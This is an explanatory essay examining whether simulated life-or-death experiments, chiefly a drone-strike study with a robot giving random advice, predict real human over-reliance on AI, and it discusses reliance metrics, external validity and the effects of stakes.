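# Do simulated life-or-death decisions predict how people over-rely on AI in practice?

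## What do these experiments measure, and what would it mean for a result to hold in practice?

Overtrust in artificial intelligence (AI) means trusting a machine more than its reliability on the task warrants. The topic grew out of older research on automation, and it matters more as organisations adopt software that recommends diagnoses, loan decisions or targets. Researchers cannot give volunteers bad advice about real missile strikes or real casualties, so they simulate decisions with grave stakes and count how often people follow the machine's advice. The conclusions we can draw from those counts about behaviour outside the laboratory depend on exactly what the researchers counted and how closely the laboratory resembles the setting of interest.

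Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put participants in charge of a simulated drone. Participants saw eight greyscale images for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for an enemy or for a civilian ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed with them, disagreeing at random in half of the trials. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire. In the first of two experiments, they changed their answer in 58.3% of the disagreements.

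That figure is a reversal rate, the share of disagreements with the machine after which a person abandons their initial answer, whether or not the machine is right. On its own, it doesn't measure how often people overtrust machines or predict what drone crews will do.

### Trust, reliance and overtrust

The most cited definition of trust in this field, which comes from the study of automation, is an attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal under uncertainty and vulnerability. In *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies and found this definition in six of them. Twelve gave no definition of trust.

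Reliance means acting on the machine's advice, which people can do whatever their attitude toward the machine. As Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, someone may think poorly of a system and still have to use it. Attitudes can also fail to match the quality of the advice. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) gave 131 people mock-up AI advice on sorting images and made the advice much worse partway through. After the decline, participants reported more trust and less distrust. The task was low-stakes and each attitude was measured with a single question, but the result is a reason to be wary of using a questionnaire to measure behaviour, or good judgment about a machine.

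Overtrust is an attitude of trusting a machine more than its real reliability justifies. An experimenter who records only choices has to infer it, because people may also follow wrong advice out of haste, a wish to conform, or uncertainty about what was on the screen. Holbrook and colleagues asked participants to rate the robot's intelligence partly to separate belief in its competence from deference.

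Automation bias, a related term, is the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking of the evidence. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define it more loosely as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The narrower definition is useful because people can skip the check without overestimating the machine, for example when they have no time.

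Over-reliance can lead to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. The drone task can produce only errors of commission, since the robot always gives an opinion. A radiologist makes an error of omission by passing over a tumour that a scan-reading program left unmarked. *The Development of Overtrust* describes a milder version, in which participants imagined going on holiday and leaving a cat in the care of a feeding robot. They could make a control call to check on the feeding, but doing so meant missing a jungle trip. After a run of successful feedings the robot failed, and the researchers counted those who had skipped the call as overtrusting. These participants had failed to monitor the robot, but had not followed a wrong recommendation. A high rate of commission errors in one task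 does not guarantee a high rate of omission errors in another.

Under-reliance, often called algorithm aversion, is the opposite failure, in which people reject correct advice from a machine. If the machine is good, under-reliance can cause deaths as easily as over-reliance can, and an experiment that looks only at cases where the machine is wrong will not detect it.

### Four outcomes, and the rates that follow from them

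Advice is right or wrong, and a person follows it or rejects it. The four combinations appear below with invented numbers and the names used in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). Suppose Ana makes 100 decisions between two options, with advice from a machine that is right 70 times.

| | Ana follows | Ana rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 66 (correct adherence) | 4 (detrimental overriding) | 70 |
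| Advice wrong | 18 (detrimental adherence) | 12 (corrective overriding) | 30 |

Ana's final decision is right 78 times (66 + 12), more often than the machine alone. She ends up following the advice in 18 of the 30 trials where it is wrong, so her wrong-advice following rate is 60%.

Calculating the reversal rate also requires Ana's first answers, from before the machine gave its own. Suppose 70 of them were right. She and the machine agreed on 60 trials, where both were right in 50 and both were wrong in 10. They disagreed on the other 40, and each was right in 20 of those. Ana reversed her answer in 24 of the 40, a rate of 60%. Sixteen of those reversals corrected a mistake and eight created one.

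Ben starts with the same first answers, uses the same machine and reverses the same number of answers, but he chooses badly when to defer to it. He corrects eight mistakes and makes sixteen new ones.

| Rate | How to compute it | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall following rate | advice followed ÷ all trials | 84% | 84% |
| Reversal rate | reversals ÷ disagreements | 60% | 60% |
| Wrong-advice following rate | wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice | 60% | 87% |
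| Rejection of right advice | right advice rejected ÷ all right advice | 6% | 17% |
| Relative AI reliance | switches to right advice ÷ disagreements in which the machine is right | 80% | 40% |
| Relative self-reliance | refusals of wrong advice ÷ disagreements in which the person is right | 60% | 20% |
| Final accuracy | right final answers ÷ all trials | 78% | 62% |

Two people can have the same reversal rate and the same overall following rate even if one gains eight points of accuracy from the machine and the other loses eight. This is why Raees and Papangelis class switching and agreement as measures of reliance that don't show whether the reliance was appropriate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the same rate of following can go with a final accuracy anywhere from 33.3% to 100%. That range arises when the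 machine is right in two thirds of two-option cases and the person follows it in two thirds. Every answer is right if the person rejects exactly the wrong advice, but only a third are right if all the rejections fall on right advice.

Accuracy alone does not show whether someone can tell when a machine is right. In a task with two options, someone who follows a machine at rate *r* without any sense of when it is right has an expected accuracy of *ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*), where *a* is the probability that the machine is right. This rises with *r* whenever *a* is above one half. Schoeffer and colleagues' *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* makes the same point, that "blindly" following more advice raises expected accuracy without improving discernment. With Ana's machine, someone who blindly followed 84% of the advice would be right about 64% of the time on average.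 Ben is right 62% of the time, slightly less than that.

Mishra and colleagues found something similar with real participants. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with AI advice, and some could see whether the system's readings of the photographs and the specifications agreed. The experimenters had fixed the advice to be right 75% of the time whether or not the readings agreed, so agreement was no guide to whether the advice was correct. Participants who saw agreement followed the advice more, but became no better at telling good advice from bad.

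Studies define "over-reliance rate" differently. Ana followed wrong advice 18 times, but in ten of those trials she had already made the same mistake by herself, so the advice did not change her answer. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 studies they reviewed use a definition that counts all 18 as over-reliance, which gives 60%. Another ten use a definition that excludes the shared mistakes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses this narrower definition, under which a person over-relies only by switching from a right answer to a wrong one. Ana did so in eight of the 20 disagreements in which she was initially right, or 40%. The formula that Raees and Papangelis print divides the eight by all 40 disagreements, which gives 20%. Percentages from different studies may therefore not be comparable if their denominators differ.

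A person can follow every piece of wrong advice without overtrusting the machine. If a machine is right 95 times in 100, and a person who is right 60 times in 100 cannot spot its five errors, the sensible policy is to follow it every time, which gives a wrong-advice following rate of 100%. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define over-reliance as relying on the machine more than a rational decision-maker would. They also calculate the best score possible at a person's own level of reliance. The gap between that score and the person's actual score comes from failing to distinguish cases where they should follow the machine from cases where they should not. The rest of the shortfall from the rational decision-maker's score comes from following the machine too often or too seldom.

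In the drone task, the robot agreed or disagreed at random, so its opinion was right about half the time and its performance did not justify deferring to it. But participants received no feedback on accuracy and could not have found this out. Their reversals are good evidence of overtrust relative to the robot's true reliability, but it is less clear whether they were unreasonable given what participants knew.

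### The four parts of external validity

External validity is the degree to which a result holds beyond the people, settings, tasks and measures studied. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adopts a standard division of the problem into persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. An experiment's external validity can't be settled in general because it depends on the situation to which the result is applied. The drone experiment might be a good guide to how civilians deal with a talking robot but a poor guide to how an air force picks targets.

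Study volunteers may differ from the people who do the job in skill, in how they were selected, and in how much they have seen machines fail. The setting also differs, because a single laboratory session has no chain of command, no colleague to consult and no inquiry afterwards. The treatment in these experiments is the advice, including who or what gives it, how it is phrased and how often it is wrong, so a humanoid that says it disagrees is a different treatment from a coloured box around a vehicle on a screen. Researchers may also record a changed answer when the outcome of interest is a missile launch or harm to a patient weeks later.

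A base rate is how often an event, such as a machine error or a disease, occurs in a set of cases. Experimenters make errors common because they need enough of them to analyse. Ana received wrong advice in 30 of 100 trials and followed it in 18, a rate of 60%. If a deployed system erred once in 100 cases and her rate stayed the same, she would follow wrong advice an average of 0.6 times per 100 cases. There is little reason to assume her rate would stay the same, since someone who hardly ever sees an error may well stop looking for one.

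Some of these gaps are easier to study than others. If a sample includes both novices and experts, researchers can see whether expertise matters and, to some extent, reweight the results towards the group they care about. They cannot do this for a factor that never varies within the study. No participant in a simulated life-or-death task faces a real death, so those trials alone cannot show what would change if one did.

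Researchers try to narrow that gap through surface realism or psychological realism. Surface realism is resemblance to the actual task, with the same displays, procedures and noise. Psychological realism is producing the same state of mind. A vignette, which is a written or pictured case that a participant judges with no real person affected, has very little surface realism but may still have some psychological realism. Holbrook and colleagues said explicitly that they meant their task to instil a sense of grave stakes, not to model how the military identifies targets. They reminded participants that errors could bring suffering and death to children. It would therefore be unfair to fault the experiment for its unrealistic symbols, but it is fair to ask whether such a reminder produces the state of mind of someone about to kill.

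### Absolute and relative agreement

Driving researchers have worked on this problem for longer, and they can test people both in a simulator and on a road. They distinguish absolute validity from relative validity, which *Beyond Basics* illustrates with sober and drunk drivers. A simulator has absolute validity if measures such as speed show no statistical difference from those on the road. It has relative validity if the numbers differ but alcohol changes them in a similar way in both places. By the same standards, a simulation of decisions made with AI advice has absolute validity if it produces the same rates as in practice, and relative validity if it matches only the direction or ranking of effects.

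In another invented example, 60% of participants in a laboratory follow wrong advice, and the share falls to 40% when the machine displays its confidence. In a hospital, the share falls from 15% to 10%. The laboratory rates are four times the hospital's, so they are useless for estimating how often clinicians err. They still identify correctly which display leads to fewer errors, and a hospital could use them to choose between the two. It could not use them to work out how many errors the new display would prevent, because the drop is 20 percentage points in the laboratory and five in the hospital.

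Research on driving suggests that simulations can meet the lesser standard, but don't always do so. A review chapter, *Simulator Validity*, concludes that simulator driving approximates road driving well enough for most research, but that anyone who needs absolute values will generally have to measure them on the road. *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, by Wynne, Beanland and Salmon, is less encouraging. Of 44 studies that compared simulated with real driving, about half found absolute or relative validity and a third found neither. More faithful simulators did not consistently give more valid results, so adding detail to a weak simulation may not fix it.

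A simulator can also be valid for some measures and not others. *Driving simulator validity*, a survey of validation studies on the simulator of the Dutch research organisation TNO and on others, reports that mid-level simulators generally achieved absolute validity for route choice, but only relative validity for speed and lateral control. Similarly, an overtrust task could correctly predict which machines people prefer to consult but not how often they obey them. Nobody can run the matching comparison for missile strikes, so for the gravest decisions even relative validity is an assumption that needs support from indirect evidence.

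### Who takes part, and with what machine

A recent review by Raees and Papangelis gives some idea of how far these experiments usually are from practice. It covered 22 studies of appropriate reliance, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Twenty used lay users or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Seven simulated the AI instead of running a real one, and 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The tasks included classifying birds, solving mazes and judging hotel reviews. About half of the studies acknowledged the problem of recruiting laypeople for tasks they knew little about or had no stake in.

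Twenty of the 22 also used a two-step procedure, in which people answer first and then see the advice. Researchers need that first answer to compute the reversal rate, the measure they favour in the laboratory. If a deployed system shows its recommendation next to the evidence from the start, it records no first answer, so researchers can't compute a reversal rate for it.

Simulation is even more prominent in research on trust. Abramson and colleagues reviewed 33 studies and found that simulated or prototype systems were the most common type, used in 13, followed by conversational AI in ten. They argue that simulation lets researchers isolate one factor at a time, which is difficult with unpredictable real systems, but they doubt that findings from prototypes will always transfer to deployed systems. Twenty-four of the 33 studies measured trust only through participants' self-reports, while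 just two measured it only through behaviour.

Using a simulated machine can also narrow the pool of participants. Peters and Scharlau excluded current and former computer science students from their laboratory sessions because those students were less likely to believe the cover story. The reason is sound, but the exclusion removed some of the people who know most about how such systems fail.

These reviews cover only part of the research. Raees and Papangelis excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the 22 they kept are among the more careful in the field. Abramson and colleagues included only studies of how design features affect trust. It is also unclear which way the shortage of experts biases the results. Raees and Papangelis report that people without expertise tend to rely more on AI advice, especially as tasks grow more complex, which suggests that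 lay samples overstate the problem. But a professional who has seen a system be right for years may check it less than someone new to it would.

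## How does a simulated decision to kill work, and what did it find?

The drone task that Holbrook and colleagues designed is a short-term memory test with a military framing. Participants had to remember which of two symbols they had seen on a photograph, and then decide how much weight to give a robot whose answer differed from theirs. The details of the procedure determine what participants could reasonably have believed about the robot.

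### One trial, from the photographs to the missile

Before the first trial, participants watched a slideshow that explained the task and showed civilians, including children, and the destruction left by a drone strike. The researchers told them that some of the 12 destinations held violent enemies, such as ISIS members, and that others held civilian allies. Sparing enemies would also lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect civilians by never firing.

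The robot then introduced itself as a partner. It said that it could process images of this kind but might make mistakes, that its software was separate from the program showing the images, and that the participant would make the final decisions. In the single practice trial, it agreed with whatever the participant answered.

Each real trial opened with eight aerial photographs of buildings, shown over 5.2 seconds. Four had a checkmark, meaning enemy, and four had a tilde, meaning ally. One photograph, always from the middle of the series, then reappeared without its mark and stayed on the screen until the participant answered "enemy" or "ally". Participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

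Next the robot gave its opinion. It had turned towards the photographs as if watching them, but it did not process them. Its disagreements followed a fixed order and the photographs appeared in random order, so it disagreed with both right and wrong answers. Participants then answered again and gave a new confidence rating.

The robot also commented on the second answer. If the participant still disagreed, the robot repeated its disagreement, and if the participant had switched to agree with it, it might thank them for changing their mind. Participants fired or withdrew only after this comment. Firing set off an animation of the site exploding, but participants did not learn whether the people there had been enemies.

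The researchers tested the difficulty in advance so that the symbols would be hard enough to remember that participants had a reason to listen to the robot, but easy enough that they had a reason to resist it. Holbrook describes the resulting task as "doable but hard" in UC Merced's *Study* (2024), a press release from the university where most of the team worked.

### Two experiments and four kinds of robot

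The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 135 undergraduates, who received course credit. It tested whether a physically present robot would sway people more than an image of one. About half of the students worked beside a humanoid robot 1.75 metres tall, and the rest saw an animated version of it projected at the same height.

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 423 adults in the United States through the online platform Prolific and paid them $4.50 each. The participants' average age was 42, compared with 21 for the students. The researchers varied how humanlike the robot was. One group met the animated humanoid from the first experiment, and another met a box-like device that had cameras and spoke the same lines. A third group met the same device, but it stopped speaking after the introduction and gave its verdicts in a text box.

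| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 adults online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers changed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Missile decisions that went against the first answer, after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Answers that were right after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

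The study's firmest result is that people changed their answers more often when the robot disagreed with them than when it agreed. The program fixed in advance when the robot would disagree, so the robot's opinion must have caused the difference. Second thoughts or memory slips would have led people to change their answers in both kinds of trial.

The robot's form mattered much less. Participants changed their answers about equally often when the physical robot disagreed with them as when the projection did. In the second experiment, they changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with the humanoid, 68.9% with the talking device and 65.1% with the silent one. Holbrook and colleagues report a small but statistically significant effect of humanlike behaviour on these changes. However, their test compares disagreement trials with agreement trials, so the few reversals in agreement trials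 also affect the result. In disagreement trials alone, participants changed their answers 2.8 percentage points more often with the humanoid than with the silent device. With six disagreements per participant, the standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points, even before adjusting for the similarity between answers from the same person, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

People reversed their decisions in almost two thirds of disagreements with the silent device, even though it could not look disappointed, argue or thank anyone. Social pressure from a talking partner may have added something, but it cannot account for most of the reversals.

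The reversal rate was nine percentage points higher in the second experiment than in the first, a difference more than twice the largest gap between any two robots in the second. The sample, the room, the screens and the participants' success at the memory task all differed between the experiments, and the design can't show which of these caused the increase. But the rate is unlikely to be a constant of human behaviour if it changes this much when the same team runs nearly the same task on different people.

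According to the press release, about two thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the published percentages are shares of disagreements, not of people. A rate near 58% could arise if every student reversed three or four answers out of six, or if 58% of the students always obeyed the robot and the rest never did. Training everyone a little might help in the first case, but in the second it would be better to find the people who always obey.

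### What the reversals did to accuracy

If participants had reversed their answers regardless of whether they were right, their accuracy after a disagreement would have been *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*, where *p* is first-answer accuracy and *r* is the reversal rate. The first term covers right answers that people kept, and the second covers wrong answers that they abandoned. For the students, this gives 0.721 × 0.417 + 0.279 × 0.583, or about 46%. Their actual accuracy was 53.8%.

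The students did better than this because they reversed their wrong answers more often than their right ones. If their first answers were as accurate in disagreement trials as they were overall, the published averages imply that they reversed about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones. The researchers' statistical model gives almost the same gap, with the odds of a reversal about 2.3 times as high after a wrong answer.

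In 100 disagreements, a typical student corrected 20 mistakes and abandoned 38 right answers. Raees and Papangelis define appropriate reliance as telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly. The students managed this a little, although nothing in the advice indicated whether it was correct. They seem to have relied on the strength of their own memories. Those who kept their answer despite the disagreement had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who changed it.

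The students' wrong-advice following rate was higher than their reversal rate, at roughly 66%, because it also counts the mistakes that the robot endorsed.

In trials where the robot disagreed, the accuracy of final choices fell to about 50%. The press release gives that figure for the robot's advice in general, but when the robot agreed, people kept their answers and were right about as often as before. Across all trials, the students' accuracy fell from 72% to roughly 63%, half the drop in the disagreement trials alone.

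Two results from the second experiment seem to conflict. If people had reversed right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy would have fallen to about 45%, but Holbrook and colleagues report 41.3%. For accuracy to be that low, people would have had to reverse about 70% of their right answers and about 62% of their wrong ones. Yet the researchers' own model for this experiment shows that wrong answers were more likely to change, as they were among the students. If people favored changing wrong answers as strongly as the model shows, accuracy should have been around 50%.

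The two results are consistent only if first answers were right in more than 75% of the disagreement trials, compared with 65.0% of all trials. A difference that large is unlikely because the photographs appeared in random order. The article does not explain the figure. The reversal rate of 67.3% does not depend on it, but the reported loss of 23.7 points of accuracy does. That loss is best left out of any estimate until someone recomputes it from the researchers' archived data.

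### Whether this was overtrust

Participants trusted the robot far too much, given its true reliability. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* describes a rational decision-maker who knows how accurate both the person and the AI are. Because the robot's opinions were random, this decision-maker would gain nothing by ever switching to them.

The participants did not know that the opinions were random. To see what they could sensibly have done, suppose that two judges assess a target independently, that enemies and allies are equally likely, and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If the judges disagree, exactly one of them is right. Let *p* be the person's accuracy and *m* the accuracy that the person believes the machine to have. The probability that the person's own answer is the right one is then

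*p*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*m*].

A student who is right 72% of the time and thinks the robot is right 80% of the time would expect to be right when the robot is wrong in 0.72 × 0.20 = 14.4% of all cases, and wrong when the robot is right in 0.28 × 0.80 = 22.4%. When they disagree, the student's answer therefore has a probability of 14.4 ÷ 36.8, or 0.39, of being right, so switching is the better choice. If the student instead believes the robot is guessing, the probability is 0.72 and switching is a mistake. In general, switching is the better choice whenever the machine seems more accurate than oneself.

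A participant's accuracy also varies from trial to trial. Someone who barely remembers the symbol might have a 55% chance of being right, and a machine that is only slightly more accurate would then be worth following. The table shows both cases and the number of disagreements a person would expect in 12 trials.

| Believed accuracy of the machine | Chance that one's own answer is right after a disagreement, if *p* = 0.72 | The same, if *p* = 0.55 | Expected disagreements in 12 trials, if *p* = 0.72 | The same, if *p* = 0.55 |
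|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 3.9 | 5.5 |

Whether the participants were unreasonable therefore depends largely on whether they had reason to think the robot's judgment was better than their own. Holbrook and colleagues note that the robot had said it could be wrong and then disagreed with participants half of the time, which might have made them wary.

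Neither is strong evidence that the robot was guessing. A machine that is right 80% or even 95% of the time is fallible, and the robot didn't say how often it was right. The table shows that a student with an accuracy of 72% should expect 4.4 disagreements in 12 trials with a machine that is right 80% of the time, and six with one that guesses. Six disagreements are only about 1.5 times as likely with the guessing machine as with the 80% machine. A student who began by giving each possibility an even chance would finish the experiment only 61% sure that the robot was guessing.

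Even that is generous, because it assumes that the students knew their own accuracy, which the researchers never told them. People who were bad at the task would also disagree often with a good robot. Someone who believed they were 55% accurate would expect 5.6 disagreements with a machine that was 80% accurate, close to the six that occurred.

Many participants do seem to have thought of themselves as less capable than the robot. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 on average and their own at 2.85, on a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good". The more capable they thought the robot was compared with themselves, the more often they reversed their decisions. Participants also rated every version of the robot as highly intelligent, including the silent device, and in both experiments those who rated its intelligence highest reversed their decisions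 most often.

Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people changed their answers at least partly because they believed the robot was competent, and not merely to conform. This is plausible, but participants rated the robot after the last trial. Someone who had just deferred to it four or five times might call it intelligent to make sense of having done so.

The confidence ratings suggest that many participants gave way without much conviction that the robot was right. A person who is 55% sure of an answer and switches because the machine is right 80% of the time should end up about 77% sure of the new one. The students who reversed were no more confident afterwards than before, with averages of 48.4 and 48.9. In the second experiment, confidence rose by four points. The comparison is rough because the 0-to-100 scale does not measure probability exactly. Some participants may have thought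 the robot was only slightly better than themselves, or seen little reason to insist on a guess.

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can attribute a poor decision to bias only if they gave participants enough information to work out, in principle, what the best decision was. This information includes how reliable the advice is and how the researchers will score the answers. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find flawed behaviour, they judged that only ten met this standard in at least one condition.

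Participants in the drone task had no way to learn how accurate the robot was, and they earned the same credit or payment however well they did. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, the experiment therefore shows that people followed worthless advice, but not that they reasoned badly in following it.

Holbrook and colleagues left the information out on purpose. They wanted to study ambiguity, where a decision-maker doesn't know even the odds, because many grave decisions are like that. Someone prioritising casualties may not learn for hours, if ever, whether a recommendation was sound. This is a good reason for the design, but without the missing information there is no benchmark for calling the participants' behaviour irrational.

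Holbrook, Holman and colleagues give an account of overtrust that is easier to apply in their earlier paper, *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*. They describe it as underestimating either the harm that could come from following a robot or the probability that its advice is faulty. Participants who rated a machine that gave random advice as nearly "good" at the task had clearly underestimated that probability. In the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), even workers who choose rationally how much to hand over to an AI system may over-rely on it if they overestimate its accuracy.

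People overtrusted an untested machine, but this was fairly forgivable because they felt unsure and a university laboratory had presented it as a partner. A drone crew or hospital team with months of experience with a system would have much more evidence for judging it, and could deserve more blame for reversing their decisions at the same rate.

The evidence also doesn't show that people defer to machines in particular. No participant received advice from a human partner, and the researchers acknowledge that uncertain people commonly change their minds when anyone disagrees with them. Participants might have reversed their decisions just as often if a fellow student had given the random opinions.

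The task also can't show whether the robot stopped people from checking the evidence, as automation bias implies. The symbol had vanished before the robot spoke, so participants could check only their memories. A person who can zoom in on an image, order another scan or ask a colleague doesn't have to rely on either their own memory or the robot, and the task doesn't measure how often people would use these options.

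### Whether participants treated it as life or death

Holbrook and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that participants took the task seriously. Participants said so in questionnaires, and the students said so again in interviews after the session. In both experiments, people were also less willing to change a first answer of "ally" than one of "enemy", which the researchers interpret as a reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

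The questionnaires are the weakest evidence that participants took the simulation seriously. In the second experiment, the researchers kept only those who reported taking the task seriously, which partly explains why the final sample appeared serious. The experimenters had also just urged the students to treat the simulation as real, and few people in that position would admit to having treated it as a game.

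The reluctance to change "ally" to "enemy" is better evidence because it appears in what people did. A sensible person would also be reluctant if killing civilians were worse than sparing enemies. Suppose again that a student who is 72% accurate answers "ally" and a robot thought to be 80% accurate says "enemy". The target then has a 61% chance of being an enemy. Firing makes sense only if wrongly killing allies is less than about 1.6 times as bad as wrongly sparing enemies. Anyone who thinks it is twice as bad should withdraw, even though the robot is more likely to be right.

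Holbrook and colleagues infer that in practice people may be harder to sway towards harm than away from it. The pattern shows that participants attended to what the symbols stood for, but not that the decision felt anything like a real decision to kill, since video game players also avoid shooting their own side.

A more basic gap is that the study had no low-stakes version of the task. Researchers could have given other participants the same photographs, symbols and robot, but told them that the checkmarks and tildes marked parcels for two delivery vans. If those participants had also reversed about 60% of their answers, the threat of killing children would have made no detectable difference, and the study would be about memory and advice in general. A rate of 80% would have meant that the grave framing made people more careful, and a rate of 40% that it made them more dependent on the robot.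 The published results are compatible with all three outcomes.

Without that comparison, "overtrust in life-or-death decisions" describes the story participants heard, and we can't tell how that story affected the 58.3% or the 67.3%. The researchers argue that the reversals are striking "given the simulated stakes", assuming that high stakes should make people resist a machine more. But a participant who wants to avoid a terrible mistake and has no way to check still does best by going with whichever judge seems more accurate. Higher stakes are a reason to gather more evidence, which the task did not allow.

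The task's reliance on memory also limits the results because remembering whether a building carried a checkmark or a tilde requires no knowledge of buildings, weapons or how combatants behave. An experienced analyst would therefore have little advantage over a student. Analysts who study real footage can give reasons for their judgments and look for flaws in the reasons provided with a machine's advice, but in this task neither the participant's judgment nor the machine's advice could be supported with reasons.

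Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They say that the task was not meant to resemble military procedures and was not particularly stressful. They call for further research that uses more realistic methods and recruits soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff. Holbrook goes further in the press release, suggesting that the findings could apply to police officers whom an AI system influences to use lethal force, to paramedics deciding whom to treat first and, to some degree, to people buying a home.

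## Do higher stakes change how far people follow a machine?

The drone experiments had no low-stakes version, but other researchers have raised the stakes while keeping the machine the same. The stakes can be harm to someone in a story, money the participant can win or lose, or real consequences for another person. A result for one kind may not hold for the others.

### Why stakes could push in either direction

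Checking a machine's answer takes effort, and people may decide that the effort isn't worth it. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, express this as a rule for a rational person who can either accept the machine's answer or work on the problem alone. Let *p* be the person's chance of being right alone, *m* the machine's chance of being right, *e* the cost of the effort, and *s* the stakes, meaning the difference in value between a right and a wrong outcome. The person accepts the machine's answer whenever

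*m* ≥ *p* − *e* ÷ *s*.

Suppose someone is right 80% of the time, a machine is right 70% of the time, and the person would give up two pence to avoid working on a problem. If ten pence are at stake, they accept any machine that is right at least 60% of the time, so they follow this one even though it is less accurate than they are. If a pound is at stake, the threshold rises to 78% and they do the work themselves.

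Higher stakes should therefore reduce over-reliance that comes from saving effort. They won't help someone who wrongly believes that the machine is more accurate, or someone who can't improve their answer by working harder. Participants in the drone task couldn't improve their answers this way because they had only their memories to check.

People may also want someone to share the blame. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests this as one reason why people followed a faulty robot during a smoke-filled evacuation. We can add this to the model as extra blame, *b*, for a mistake made after rejecting the machine's advice. The threshold then falls by a further (1 − *p*)*b* ÷ *s*. Unlike the saving in effort, this term doesn't shrink as the stakes rise if the blame rises in proportion. If *b* is always a quarter of *s*, someone who is right 80% of the time will follow a machine that is right 75%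 of the time, however much is at stake. If blame grows faster than the stakes, people will defer more as the stakes rise.

### When the danger is only a story

When researchers ask people whether they want an algorithm involved at all, people are generally less willing when the stakes are higher. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) varied the described consequences of a decision in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, and found that people avoided the algorithm more often when the consequences were more serious. A later laboratory experiment, *When it really matters*, found that people were less willing to use an algorithm for especially important decisions, even though it was recognisably better than a human expert.

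Surveys show a similar preference. Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, asked 923 people in Switzerland how far AI should be involved in 17 tasks, from 0 for a human alone to 100 for AI alone. The average was 67 for searching for information and 22 for delivering a court judgment. People wanted less AI in tasks where they thought errors were riskier, but risk was not the only consideration. They saw composing a song as the least risky task, yet their average rating for AI involvement in it was only 33.

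People may not resist a machine in a life-or-death decision as much as these results seem to suggest, because choosing whether to have a machine is different from deciding what to do once it has given its advice. A hospital or an army often makes the first choice for its staff. Someone who would rather not have an AI involved may still give way when its advice contradicts their judgment, especially if they are unsure.

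The cat-feeding experiment in *The Development of Overtrust* comes closer to the second decision, because every participant already had the robot. Over 28 imagined days, the 110 participants called to check on the cat less often as the robot kept working, averaging 3.2 calls in the first week and 2.3 in the third. The robot then failed three days in a row, and 58.2% of the cats died.

The paper questions whether participants would have made the same choices if a real pet's life had been in danger, and the design gives some grounds for this doubt. Participants who made the call had to watch a dull video of a car journey, while those who skipped it saw interesting pictures of the jungle. Checking therefore had a small but real drawback (*e* in the model above), while the harm from not checking (*s*) was imaginary and mattered only as much as participants cared about a fictional cat. This would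 make people check less than they would for a real cat.

Participants said they had behaved much as they would in reality. Pet owners lost 51% of the cats and other participants lost 63%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers argue that real danger might change the overall level of trust but probably not which influences matter most. They did not test this claim of relative validity, because the cat's life was at stake for every participant.

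Virtual reality can make a fictional danger more vivid. For a dissertation, Hösterey developed a simulation in which participants work at different heights and may appear to fall if they make a mistake. In the first experiment on how risk affects reliance, 65 people diagnosed the atmosphere of a distant planet and protected a ramp against it before walking out. A wrong diagnosis could break the ramp. Everyone worked at both half a metre and 70 metres above the ground, with the same automated aid each time. For one group, the aid only narrowed down the possibilities, while for the other it gave a complete diagnosis. The second group could accept the diagnosis without checking it, although the researchers had told them to verify every one.

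Participants who got the diagnosis from the aid skipped fewer checks at 70 metres than near the ground. At both heights they checked less than the group that had to work out the diagnosis, but the gap shrank from 0.94 standard deviations near the ground to 0.69 at 70 metres. Participants' reported trust in the aid did not differ between the two heights. A second experiment, in *To (Dis)agree with Automation* (Onnasch, Hösterey and Fahrner, 2023), again found that people monitored the automation more at 70 metres. It made no detectable difference whether they had to approve the machine's actions or could only veto them.

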